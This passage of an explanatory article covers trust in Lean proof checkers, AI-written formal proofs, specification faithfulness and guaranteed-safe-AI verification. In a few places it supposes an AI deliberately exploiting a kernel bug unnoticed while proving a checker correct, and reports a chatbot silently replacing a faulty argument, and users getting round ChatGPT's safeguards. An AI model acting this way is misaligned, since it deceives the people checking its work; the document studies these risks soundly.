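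The failed attempt produced a useful tool, lean-inductive-models. It rebuilds any inductive type from five basic ones, including equality and the natural numbers, and produces ordinary Lean proofs that the rebuilt type follows the right rules. Someone proving a checker correct could then presumably interpret only the five basic types as sets, instead of every type a user might define. Breitner announced the tool on 17 August and says it made the abandoned checker a crucial step towards con-leche.

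### The theorem about con-leche

con-leche is written in Lean, and it came out with Lean 4.35.0 in October. According to de Moura, Claude wrote both the checker and its correctness proof under Breitner's "heavy supervision".

The theorem concerns *environments*. An environment is the collection of definitions, axioms and theorems that a checker has accepted. Claude proved that

every environment con-leche accepts has a model in set theory.

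A *model* assigns a set to each expression so that the expression's set is a member of its type's set. The construction follows an earlier model of Lean's logic by Carneiro, in which the proposition False corresponds to the empty set. If con-leche accepted a proof of False, the set for that proof would have to be a member of the empty set, which has no members.

This guarantee depends on several assumptions:

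- the set theory used for the model is consistent;
- the official Lean kernel, which checked the correctness proof, was right to accept it;
- Lean's compiler and runtime, which turn con-leche's source code into a running program and manage its memory and arithmetic, work correctly.

People also have to read the theorem's statement, including its definitions of "accepts" and "model", because an AI-written proof of a weaker theorem would also pass the kernel.

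The first assumption is unavoidable in some form, because Gödel's theorem prevents Lean from proving its own consistency. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) describes the set theory that matches Lean's logic. This theory is ZFC (ZF with the axiom of choice) plus the axiom that there are infinitely many *strongly inaccessible cardinals*, infinite sizes so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. Earlier work by Benjamin Werner and Carneiro had shown that Lean's logic is consistent if and only if this theory is. Bresolin and Mamino add that the two systems prove the same statements of second-order arithmetic, which covers whole numbers and sets of whole numbers.

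nanoda and the official kernel implement the same rules, so if those rules led to a contradiction, both could accept a proof of it without any programming error. Adding more independent checkers of the same rules wouldn't solve this problem. Because of the model, con-leche's theorem also rules out such a contradiction, as long as the set theory is consistent.

### con-ron and the compiler

The proof covers only con-leche's source code, so a fault in Lean's compiler or runtime could still make the running program accept a false theorem. This is plausible, since two of the August repairs concerned reference counting and an old arithmetic library.

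To make con-ron, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust code in Lean, to prove that the translation *refines* con-leche's checking algorithm. Roughly, this means that the Rust program does only what the algorithm allows, so it accepts a proof only if the algorithm would.

Rust has its own compiler and runtime, and de Moura considers it very unlikely that they contain the same bug as Lean's. A false proof that both programs accepted would probably have to exploit two unrelated faults. But con-ron gives no extra protection against a badly stated theorem or an inconsistent set theory, because its guarantee depends on con-leche's. Its users also must trust that Aeneas represents the Rust program correctly.

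Lean 4.35.0 has a defence against memory faults in the official kernel that takes less effort. When users run all the checkers, they also run a version of the kernel that stops with an error if its memory becomes corrupted, whereas the ordinary version might silently give a wrong answer.

### Speed and declined proofs

The proofs have not made the checkers slow. In October, de Moura reported that con-leche needed 0.69 times as many instructions as the official kernel to check Mathlib, and about 100 seconds on eight threads. The Lean Kernel Arena, which runs the checkers on a common set of tests, now gives an even better ratio. It converts the number of instructions into processor time at a fixed rate, so that the hardware doesn't affect the comparison:

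| Checker | Written in | Correctness proof | Time for Mathlib (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| nano-lean | Rust | no | 1.1 |
| con-ron | Rust | yes | 9.6 |
| nanoda | Rust | no | 16.0 |
| con-leche | Lean | yes | 17.0 |
| official kernel | C++ | no | 33.7 |
| lean4lean | Lean | unfinished | 40.3 |

The fastest checkers are still unverified, and one of them, nano-lean, takes about a sixteenth of con-leche's time. The difference hardly matters for most projects, because con-leche's 17 minutes of processor time is only a few minutes on an ordinary multi-core machine.

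con-leche's theorem covers soundness but not completeness. In the Lean Kernel Arena, con-leche accepts 144 of the 150 valid test proofs and declines the other six, which means that it gives no verdict. Of the 97 invalid proofs, it rejects 94 and declines three. con-ron has the same scores. Neither program gives a wrong answer, but the declined proofs include a large one of 863 MB, so some users will find that a verified checker cannot yet help them.

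The correctness proof also needs upkeep. Lean's developers are simplifying the logic that its kernels implement, and whenever a rule changes, con-leche has to change with it and Breitner has to patch the proof.

### What remains to be proved of lean4lean

Because lean4lean closely follows the official kernel's code, a proof that it is sound would also reveal more about the kernel, which nearly all Lean users rely on. Both had the Collatz bug, which was in a part of lean4lean that the unfinished proof did not yet cover. De Moura believes that anyone trying to complete that part of the proof would have found the bug. This is plausible, since a failed proof attempt also exposed the unsound product rule in BCF's checker.

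In October, de Moura expected the verification to be complete within a few months. By early December, Breitner had heard rumours that AI had finished the theory behind it, but nobody had published the result. The program itself accepts none of the invalid test proofs but wrongly rejects seven valid ones, according to the Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* page.

### Is the argument circular?

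The official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is correct, and bugs in the official kernel were the reason for writing con-leche. This looks circular, but a kernel with a bug does not accept everything. For a bug in the old kernel to cause a false theorem to pass con-leche, three things would have to go wrong together:

1. con-leche has an error that lets some false theorem through.
2. Its correctness proof is invalid at the point where that error should have shown up, and the old kernel accepts the invalid step because of a bug.
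3. The proof of the false theorem makes use of con-leche's error.

The second condition is hard to meet by accident. The Collatz exploit, for example, needed a malformed definition that the elaborator rejects, and an ordinary mistake in a proof about con-leche would not look like this. More likely, Claude would have to find and exploit the bug on purpose while it was supposed to be proving the checker correct, without Breitner noticing. AI models can find such bugs when asked to, so one cannot dismiss the possibility entirely.

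Anyone who does worry about it can check the proof with other kernels. The Lean Kernel Arena has a 669 MB test called "con-leche", which is presumably the exported project with its correctness proof. nanoda and lean4lean accept it, and so does kiota, a newer checker written from scratch in Rust, according to the Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* page. The con-leche checker also accepts it, but this is weak evidence because an unsound checker might accept a faulty proof of its own soundness.

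The older kernels therefore still have to be right, but only about one particular proof, which many people can recheck and inspect for years. Without con-leche, they would have to be right about every new proof, including proofs by producers trying to fool them.

As with Keel, AI authorship adds little risk, because the kernels check every step of the proof. An AI-written program with a checked proof is easier to trust here than a hand-written program without one, provided people have read the theorem.

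### Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis is that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from those at −2, −4, −6 and so on, have real part 1/2. The zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, or modules, with no paper explaining it.

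Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded these results by that evening:

| Checker | What it checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | all 175,187 modules | accepted |
| lean4lean | all 175,187 modules | accepted, five of them only with a higher step limit |
| nanoda | the exported proof | accepted in 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| con-leche, newest version | the exported proof, with 1,468,418 declarations | accepted in 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
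| con-leche and con-ron from Lean 4.36.0 | the exported proof | declined |

The versions in the last row did not support one of the types in the proof, a *reflexive* inductive type. Members of such a type can contain a function that returns other members, as in a tree whose nodes have infinitely many branches. The newest con-leche supported this type. Users with only the released versions would have had no verdict from a verified checker on the most famous Lean proof so far.

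The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities published a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), expressing "full confidence" in the proof. By then, the official kernel, con-ron and several other checkers had also accepted the exported file. The communities single out the two verified checkers because they address the concern that the proof might exploit a flaw in Lean's logic.

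If Lean proves the Riemann hypothesis, the hypothesis is true as long as Lean's logic is consistent, whether or not inaccessible cardinals exist. If the hypothesis were false, a finite calculation could locate a zero off the critical line, and Lean could check that calculation. Lean would then prove both the hypothesis and its negation, so its logic would be inconsistent.

Others repeated the checks. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the official kernel, run on the University of Waterloo's computers, accepted all the modules, and that nanoda found no errors in 1,484,729 declarations. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, released a much shorter proof of the same theorems, with about 76,000 lines in 794 modules. In a five-hour run by Rubinstein, the official kernel, a version of that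 kernel with memory protection, nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron all accepted it.

### A condition that is always true

One objection to Alpöge's proof came from J. L. Nielsen, who had read the code. Part of the argument carries a condition with a geometric name, but the code defines this condition as True, so everything satisfies it. Nielsen concluded that the archive proved only the tautology that the Riemann hypothesis equals itself.

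*Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (Schiller, 2026) tests this objection. Schiller compiled the archive, which took 52 hours on a 20-core machine, then traced everything the final theorem depends on, directly or indirectly, and found 1,478,219 definitions, theorems and other items. Nielsen was right that the trivial condition is among them and a more demanding version is not.

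However, the conclusion does not follow. A lemma of the form "if C, then D" is useless if C can never hold, but if C always holds, the lemma gives D outright. A condition that is always true is harmless, and the final theorem has no conditions at all. Schiller also looked for places where the argument extracts information from the proof of the trivial condition and found none. The argument packages that proof with a fact about lattices, and later steps use the fact about lattices.

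Schiller did not show that the proof would still compile without the condition, and did not trace Nielsen's other examples, such as equations that hold because the code defines one side as a copy of the other. But the logical point applies to those examples too. An inequality in a proof is valid because someone has proved it, even if they defined one of its quantities just to make the inequality hold.

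Nielsen is right that the archive's names suggest more geometry than its definitions contain. A reader who tried to learn from those names why the Riemann hypothesis holds would be misled. Schiller did not find out which of the 1.5 million items are mathematically essential. Rubinstein has begun to explain the argument in classical terms, with the help of several AI models, but the 265-page draft of 22 November still derived its central inequality from thirteen statements that it did not prove.

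## Proofs of something other than what was meant

A checker without any bugs still confirms only that a proof establishes a particular formal statement. Somebody has to compare that statement with the claim they care about, and no proof kernel can do this for them. Buzzard's November post on the Xena blog illustrates the problem with a line of Lean that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n

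In words, the Lean statement is that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then a^n + b^n does not equal c^n. Fermat's theorem is about positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers, written ℕ, include 0. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the Lean statement is false. Adding the condition that a, b and c are positive would fix it.

Lean compiles the line anyway, because a statement can be well-formed without being true. This mistake is fairly harmless, since anyone who tried to prove the statement would fail and look for the reason. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous. If someone had mistyped n ≥ 3 as n > n, which no number satisfies, Lean would accept a one-line proof of a statement still named after Fermat.

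### Four questions about AI-written Lean code

Buzzard recommends asking four questions before believing that Lean has confirmed a result, especially if an AI wrote the code:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

The second question can take powerful hardware to answer, even though it sounds trivial. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory. Buzzard declined to vouch for anything until Anthropic provided a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory, on which the code compiled.

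Software can do most of the checking for the last three questions, using the list of axioms, Comparator and the additional checkers. The first question needs a reader who understands both the mathematics and Lean.

In *The Footprint Moved*, the AI-written website Artificial Wasteland applies the four questions to the 26 Lean files behind its own pages. It reports that six kernels accepted all 26 files, but that thirteen statements on the pages claimed more than the files prove. The count is rough because AI agents did the reading. In most of the further discrepancies they reported, the file proves something about its own definition, while the page describes the real thing that the definition is supposed to represent.

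### Thousands of lines behind one statement

Anyone who knows Lean can see what is wrong with the Fermat example, because it uses only basic arithmetic. Other statements rely on long chains of definitions. The AI company Axiom recently announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem that every finite simple group (a building block for all finite groups) belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 sporadic groups. The file with the theorem's statement imports more than 250,000 lines from an AI-generated library, and about 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that determine what the theorem means.

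Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. In his view, the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. But this is evidence against only one kind of error. If the code defined one of the sporadic groups wrongly, the true group would probably be missing from the list, making the theorem false and impossible to prove. If a definition covered too many groups, however, the theorem would be weaker than the real classification and still provable.

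Xena reports that in about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code neither states nor proves the paper's main theorem. For example, the main theorem in the Lean code for the paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed otherwise. It published the code to accompany the papers, and Buzzard's impression is that some formalisations were unfinished on the day of release. Still, a reader who sees Lean code alongside a paper could easily assume that Lean had checked the main result.

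### Defects in Lean benchmarks

AI developers use *benchmarks*, collections of problems that people or programs have translated into Lean, to measure how well models write proofs. Every solved problem comes with a checked proof, but the statement itself can be defective. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, examined five widely used benchmarks and their offshoots, about 10,000 problems in 13 versions. Their automatic tests produced 4,833 warnings and, in 398 cases, also a certificate of the defect, such as specific values for which the statement is false or a proof that its conditions contradict each other.

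These numbers are not an error rate. Many versions are copies of the same benchmark, so a single defect may count several times, and some of the uncertified warnings are false alarms. The individual examples are more informative.

Many warnings concern arithmetic. In Lean, a function has to return a value for every input, so 2/0 is 0, √−1 is 0, and for natural numbers 2 − 3 is 0. The familiar equation (a − b) + b = a can therefore fail for natural numbers. When a = 2 and b = 3, the left side is 3.

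Another example is a problem in the benchmark CombiBench about the shortest period N after which a sequence repeats. Its Lean version required that no number smaller than N be a period, but did not exclude 0, and every sequence repeats after 0 steps. The conditions therefore contradicted each other, and a model could "solve" the problem by proving the contradiction.

Some problems were wrong before anyone translated them, so even a faithful translation would preserve the error. One problem in ProverBench gives a formula for the whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy. With u = y − 2x, the equation becomes u² − 3x² = 1, whose non-negative whole-number solutions satisfy u + x√3 = (2 + √3)^n. The benchmark has x + u√3 instead, which fails for the solution x = 1, y = 4.

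Even experts who are looking for such defects can misjudge them. As an example of a missing condition, Ammanamanchi and colleagues give a textbook exercise about linear maps whose Lean version omits the requirement that the vector space be finite-dimensional. They write that the theorem needs this requirement, but it holds in every vector space because the axiom of choice, which Lean includes, guarantees the subspace that the exercise asks for. The Lean statement is therefore a true generalization of the exercise.

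Using corrected problems, Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that the defects had raised some reported scores and lowered others. Defects can raise scores because any conclusion follows from contradictory conditions, and can lower them because a false statement cannot be proved.

### What OpenAI proved about the Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for settling whether their solutions can *blow up*, meaning that a smooth flow becomes infinitely fast at some point within a finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that solutions can blow up, and published a written proof and a Lean proof.

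Nobody disputes the formal theorem. OpenAI proved it, and Lean accepted the proof. Hales lists it among the major formalised results as "Navier-Stokes forced blowup". "Forced" means that the proof uses an external force acting on the fluid, which option C of the official problem allows.

Howlett explains in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that most experts had been thinking about a fluid without the kind of force used in OpenAI's proof. That force is also highly contrived. Later in September, three mathematicians proved that OpenAI's method cannot produce a blow-up without the force. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago concludes that the Clay problem is settled but the main problem about the equations is not.

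This gap comes from the official problem statement, which Charles Fefferman wrote in ordinary mathematical language, not from Lean. A formal statement can match that text exactly and still leave open the question that most experts wanted answered, so comparing the Lean code with the official text would not reveal the gap.

### Whether the Lean proof matches the written one

A second dispute is about OpenAI's paper. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) accept that the Lean code shows that the theorem is correct. But they say the code does not follow the paper's argument, and so gives no assurance that the argument is right.

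In one example, a chatbot was given a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, and was asked to write the argument in Lean. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). The chatbot used the correct one without mentioning the change and returned a valid Lean proof. The theorem was true, but a user who took the Lean proof as confirmation of the original argument would have been wrong.

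Their first example from the Navier–Stokes paper is Lemma 8.6. It concerns an equation Nφ = F on a torus (a square with opposite edges joined), where F is a known smooth function and N is a derivative in a fixed direction v. Write ‖G‖ᵣ for the largest absolute value that G or any of its derivatives up to order r reaches. The two versions are:

| | Bound on the solution φ |
|---|---|
| Paper | ‖φ‖ₘ ≤ C‖F‖ₘ₊₄ |
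| Lean | ‖φ‖ₘ ≤ K‖F‖ₘ₊₅ |

C and K are constants that may depend on m. The Lean version needs control over one more derivative of F, so it is weaker.

The paper's argument is short. Write F as a sum of waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k = (k₁, k₂), and let |k| be the distance of k from (0, 0). Up to constants:

1. A bound on the first m + 4 derivatives of F limits the size of wave k to (1 + |k|)^−(m+4).
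2. Solving the equation divides wave k by v·k, which can enlarge it by a factor of 1 + |k|.
3. Taking m derivatives of the solution enlarges the wave by at most |k|^m.

Multiplying these gives (1 + |k|)^−3 for each wave. About r pairs k lie at distance roughly r from zero, so the total behaves like the sum over r of r × 1/r³ = 1/r², which is finite. The Lean proof applies a general lemma that uses one more derivative and gives (1 + |k|)^−4, whose sum is also finite.

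The paper's stronger bound therefore looks right, although Lean has not checked it. The Lean proof of the final theorem needs only the weaker bound.

The second example is a larger change. In one step, the paper bounds a term involving pressure to show that two solutions of the same problem must be equal. The paper's bound depends on B, a measure of how much the two velocities differ in a region of size R. The bound in the Lean proof also depends on A, a measure of how quickly that difference varies from place to place. The paper cites a published theorem about a family of integral operators. The Lean proof uses only the easiest case of that theorem and compensates with an extra derivative, which introduces A. Neither bound obviously follows from the other.

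Both discrepancies are real, but "mistranslation" is a loaded word because it implies that the AI had to reproduce the paper's argument step by step. OpenAI describes its code as "formalizations of the results presented in" its papers, which one can read as covering the theorems but not every lemma. Reed (2026), in an article on the news site El-Balad, goes further and writes that OpenAI presents the two proofs as identical. "Proof Error" in the headline is also misleading, because a weaker bound with a valid proof is not an error.

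Bastounis and colleagues make a stronger case when they advise giving the paper the same peer review as any other. A mathematician who wants to reuse Lemma 8.6 cannot cite the Lean code for it. In Reed's article, Hansen says the group does not call the written proof wrong and adds, "Nor do we say that it is correct." When the article appeared on 8 October, it was still unclear whether OpenAI would change the Lean code or defend it.

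AI can also help with the comparison. When Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra about the passages with the two discrepancies, it described each discrepancy in about three minutes. They write that confirming the discrepancies by hand was delicate and very time-consuming.

### How hard is a faithful translation?

Bastounis and colleagues also present a theoretical result. Imagine a textbook whose author takes a polynomial p from an infinite list and defines n as the smallest natural number for which the equation

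p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0

has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, xₖ. The author then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if such an n exists. If p is x₁ + x₂ − n, no such n exists, because x₁ = n, x₂ = 0 is always a solution. An AI could still produce a version that Lean accepts. Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, so n becomes 0, r becomes 1, and Lean accepts the equation for a number that the textbook failed to define.

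To know whether a faithful translation is possible, the translator has to find out whether there is an n such that the equation fails for all x₁, …, xₖ. For nine or more unknowns, no program can answer this question for every polynomial on a suitable list, even with an imaginary device that solves the halting problem. Definitions with more alternations of "there is" and "for all" lead to still harder questions, with no upper limit on the difficulty. Bastounis and colleagues summarise this informally by calling faithful translation "harder than any computational problem".

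Like Turing's theorem, the result rules out a procedure that works in every case, but people can still translate a particular text faithfully and check the translation. Authors usually show that a number exists before they use it. Where they have not, a careful translator can decline or add the condition "if such an n exists". The theorem also does little to explain the discrepancies in the Navier–Stokes proof. Bastounis and colleagues themselves identify a simpler cause, which is that nothing makes an AI stay close to the original argument if the only test is whether Lean accepts the proof.

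A failed project shows the practical difficulty better. In spring 2026, Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, with 45,000 checked declarations. Meta's paper reported that the AI had formalised 56% of the target statements in one book. Jack McCarthy, a member of the Lean community, could not find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that the parts of the algebraic geometry the AI had proved were exactly those already in Mathlib. Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness, but mainly with other AI models.

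### A compression program with a proof

Software has the same problem, and usually nobody has written down the informal claim as carefully as a mathematician would. A good test case is lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. One of its main theorems is that, for any data smaller than one gigabyte,

decompress(compress(data)) = data.

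A later version of the theorem, in slides by Lean (2026), replaces the fixed size with a limit that the caller chooses.

The theorem guarantees that users get their data back, but a pair of functions that returned the data unchanged would also satisfy it. Other proofs and tests therefore have to show that lean-zip compresses data in the standard format. The theorem also applies only to files that lean-zip itself has compressed, so it does not cover opening damaged or malicious files.

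*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an April 2026 experiment in which a programmer had a Claude agent attack lean-zip with *fuzzing*, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to make it crash. The programmer first removed all theorems and documentation so that Claude would not give up if it learned that the code came with proofs. Sixteen fuzzers made 105,823,818 test runs in about 19 hours. They found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but found two bugs that the proofs did not cover.

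One was a missing specification. Nobody had proved anything about the part of lean-zip that reads the information at the start of each entry in a ZIP file. This information includes the size of the compressed data, and lean-zip used this size without checking it. A 156-byte file could list a size of several billion gigabytes, and lean-zip would try to allocate that much memory and crash.

The other bug was in Lean's runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime computed n + 24 in 64-bit arithmetic and requested that many bytes. If the size given in a file was 2^64 − 1, the sum wrapped around to 23. The runtime then reserved 23 bytes and allowed the program to read far more into them, overwriting whatever came next in memory. The bug was in every version of Lean 4 up to that time.

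The absence of memory errors in 105 million runs is impressive, but the proofs are only partly responsible. Lean prevents most such errors even in programs without theorems, and the unproved code that reads ZIP entries had no memory errors either, apart from the fault in the runtime. Fuzzing is mainly good at finding crashes, so the theorem is better evidence than the tests that lean-zip's output is right.

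Earlier studies of verified software also found bugs outside what the proofs covered. Researchers who tested CompCert, a C compiler with a correctness proof, found bugs in its unverified front end but none in the verified optimisation stages. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Pedro Fonseca and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three verified systems for coordinating several computers over a network, none of them in the protocols that the proofs covered. Most were where verified code interacted with the operating system or the network, and the others were in the specifications and the verification tools. In lean-zip, too, one bug was in a component that the proofs assumed was correct, and the other was in a part that no specification covered. In all these cases the proofs held for what they covered, but users who heard only that the software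 was "verified" would have expected them to cover more.

### Testing a specification before trusting it

People can look for mistakes in a specification much as they look for bugs in a program. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) does this for 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects. For each report, it provides a formal specification, a repaired version of the code, and a proof that the repair meets the specification. AI agents wrote all three, and each set had to pass a series of checks.

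One of the reports is about matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, which sometimes cut off part of a histogram. The program had computed the limits of the chart from a simplified set of points. The specification describes the smallest box around all the points:

- every point lies inside the box;
- each of the four sides touches at least one point;
- the program returns no box if there are no points, and only then.

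All three conditions are necessary. Without the first, a program could return a box around a single point, and without the second, it could always return an enormous box.

The main checks work like this:

1. The repaired code must provably meet the specification.
2. The original, faulty code must fail it. Otherwise the specification misses the very bug in the report.
3. A program makes small changes to the repaired code, such as replacing one operator with another. Most of the altered versions must fail.
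4. AI auditors look for correct behaviour that the specification forbids, which would make it too strong.
5. Other auditors try to write a wrong program that meets the specification, which would show that it is too weak.

A specification that is too weak is more dangerous to users than one that is too strong, because wrong code can satisfy it and come with a valid proof, while a specification that is too strong mostly wastes the programmer's time.

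These proofs have their own trusted base. They cover only new or changed code and use axioms to describe the existing functions it calls. Ma and colleagues test the axioms on random inputs but do not prove them. The proofs are also about a model of the repair written in a language suited to verification, while the project runs Python. A test program compares the two by running both on at least 100,000 inputs. When the model is in Lean, the test program needs an AI-written Python translation of it, and Ma and colleagues consider this translation the weakest link in their guarantee.

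They then used the specifications to evaluate Claude Opus 4.8. About a quarter of its repairs that passed every test in the original benchmark were wrong for some other input. When Claude received a correct formal specification, the share of problems it solved rose from 85.0% to 95.1%. When it had to write the specification itself, it did no better than without one, and only 56% of its specifications passed the audit. Most of the faulty ones described only part of the required behaviour.

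Faulty specifications were also more common where the repair failed. Ma and colleagues report that 92% of the specifications for unsolved problems failed the audit, compared with 51% for solved ones. These figures cannot refer to the same set of specifications as the 56%, because they imply that more than half of all specifications failed. Specifications for unsolved problems plausibly did fail more often, but how much more often is uncertain.

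The checks are much easier to run on old bugs than on new ones. When the agents wrote the benchmark's specifications, they could see the correct repair and the tests it had to pass, and the first and third checks depend on having a correct repair. A programmer with a new bug report has only a description in ordinary language, often vague. The auditors can still look for contradictions and obvious gaps, but somebody has to decide what the program was supposed to do.

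## Guaranteed safe AI

A specification for a compression program only has to describe what goes in and what comes out. When an AI system runs a pump or drives a car, the harm happens after the output has left the computer, so a proof of safety also needs a description of what the output will do. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose guarantees with three parts:

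- a *world model*, which is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects in terms of that model;
- a verifier, which produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification, ideally a proof certificate that outsiders can audit.

Work on guaranteed safe AI uses the term "verifier" loosely. It can mean anything from a set of tests to a program that searches for a proof, which a much smaller checker can then confirm.

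Dalrymple and colleagues think that tests alone cannot justify enough confidence in an AI system that could cause a catastrophe. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, and users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Statistics from testing also depend on conditions staying the same. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a failure, they write, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but human drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them. (Even without that change the inference is generous, since a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of getting through a million miles without a failure.)

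### What the guarantee claims

In its strictest form, the guarantee is that a system S meets a specification φ in every situation that a world model M allows. Where chance plays a part, it is usually a bound on a probability:

P_M(S violates φ) ≤ p.

The subscript M means that the probability is calculated in the model. To connect the model with reality, Dalrymple and colleagues require it to cover every future effect relevant to the specification. Where feasible, it should also allow more than can really happen, as the Linux kernel's analyser does when it describes a register. If the model's possibilities include everything that can really happen, a proof that covers all of them also covers reality.

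The AI system itself can remain a black box. Its outputs take effect only after they pass the check, so nobody needs to know how its developers trained it or how it works internally.

### The options for each part

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked. For the world model, there are six levels:

| Level | World model | What people have to trust |
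|---|---|---|
| 0 | none; the assumptions stay hidden in the training data and the design | the developer |
| 1 | a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | the simulator's predictions |
| 2 | a learned program that generates models of cause and effect, tested on whether it gives enough weight to models that people have made | the learning method and the tests |
| 3 | models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | the experts |
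| 4 | models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics | the laws, and measurements of the starting conditions |
| 5 | none; the specification must hold in every possible world | nothing about the world |

A sound abstraction leaves out detail but still covers every possible behaviour. Even at level 4, physics alone is not enough to determine whether a molecule is poisonous, because that depends on facts about human cells that somebody has to measure. Level 5 is realistic only for specifications that barely refer to the world, such as the one for a sorting program.

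The specification has eight levels:

| Level | Specification | What people have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | the developer |
| 1 | human judges assess the system by intuition | the judges |
| 2 | rules in ordinary language, which a black-box AI interprets | that AI's interpretation |
| 3 | hand-written formal rules for a few limited properties | that these properties are enough |
| 4 | formal rules in which neural networks recognise things such as "a person" | the networks |
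| 5 | formal rules that AI has assembled from parts, all of them audited by people | the auditors |
| 6 | hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety | the people who wrote them |
| 7 | a complete account of everything people might want, in every context | whoever decided what people want |

For the verifier, they distinguish eleven levels, some of which differ only slightly:

| Level | Evidence | What people have to trust |
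|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing quantitative | the developer |
| 1–3 | tests, which are first improvised, then standardised, then generated at random from templates | that the tests missed nothing serious |
| 4–5 | automated attacks, first from outside, then using the system's internal states | that the attacks were good enough |
| 6–7 | a search that would cover every input if it ran forever, at level 7 starting with the likeliest dangers | that it ran for long enough |
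| 8 | the same, with a formula for how much the search has not yet covered | the formula, and the part not yet covered |
| 9 | a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which can be zero | the checker |
| 10 | the same, with a proof short enough for people to read | the readers |

Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. They consider level 9 sufficient for formal proofs, since a few hundred lines of code can check a proof that nobody could read. Appel's 803-line checker showed that such a small program is realistic for a simple logic.

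A high level in one table does not make up for a low one in another. A level 9 proof about a level 1 simulator is flawless, but nobody can inspect the simulator. With a good certificate, a regulator does not need to trust the AI or the company that made it, but still has to trust the specification, the world model, the checker, and the equipment that keeps the AI from acting until its output passes the check.

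People are particularly hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a model can list everything a person might do rather than predict what they will do. The proof then has to cover every item on the list. This is safe, but it can make useful systems impossible to certify. If the model allows any pedestrian to jump in front of a car at any moment, no car that moves at a useful speed can be certified.

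### A 1% doubt about the model

Suppose a controller fills a water tank that has two sensors near the top. The specification is that the tank must not overflow. The proof has three steps:

1. The program stops the pump whenever either sensor reports that the tank is full.
2. The tank can therefore overflow only if both sensors fail during the same filling.
3. In the world model, each sensor fails in fewer than 1 in 100 fillings, independently of the other, so both fail in fewer than 1 in 10,000.

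Now suppose that the engineers see a 1% chance that the model is wrong. If they don't know in what way it might be wrong, they have to allow for the worst, which is that the tank would then overflow every time. The probability of an overflow is below

0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.0101,

or about 1 in 99. The doubt about the model has made the guarantee roughly a hundred times weaker. A better proof would hardly help, because even if the probability in the model were zero, the overall bound would still be 1 in 100. To keep the overall bound below 2 in 10,000, the engineers would need to be about 99.99% sure of the model.

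They can do better if they know what might be wrong. Perhaps the only doubt is whether the sensors share a power supply, in which case they would always fail together, though still in fewer than 1 in 100 fillings. The bound is then

0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0002,

or about 1 in 5,000. In effect, the engineers have added the shared power supply to the model. This is what Dalrymple and colleagues mean when they say that a world model should include uncertainty about itself, but it works only for errors that somebody has thought of. A new pump that fills the tank faster than the controller can react would bring back the first calculation.

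The 1% is also a judgement with no certificate. If the model is wrong, it is probably wrong for every filling and every tank with the same design, so the failures would be correlated.

In other cases, the model may be right today and wrong tomorrow. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for this. If the chance that the model goes wrong is at most ε at each step, a system that is certain to meet its specification in the model meets it in reality for n steps with probability at least

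(1 − ε)^n.

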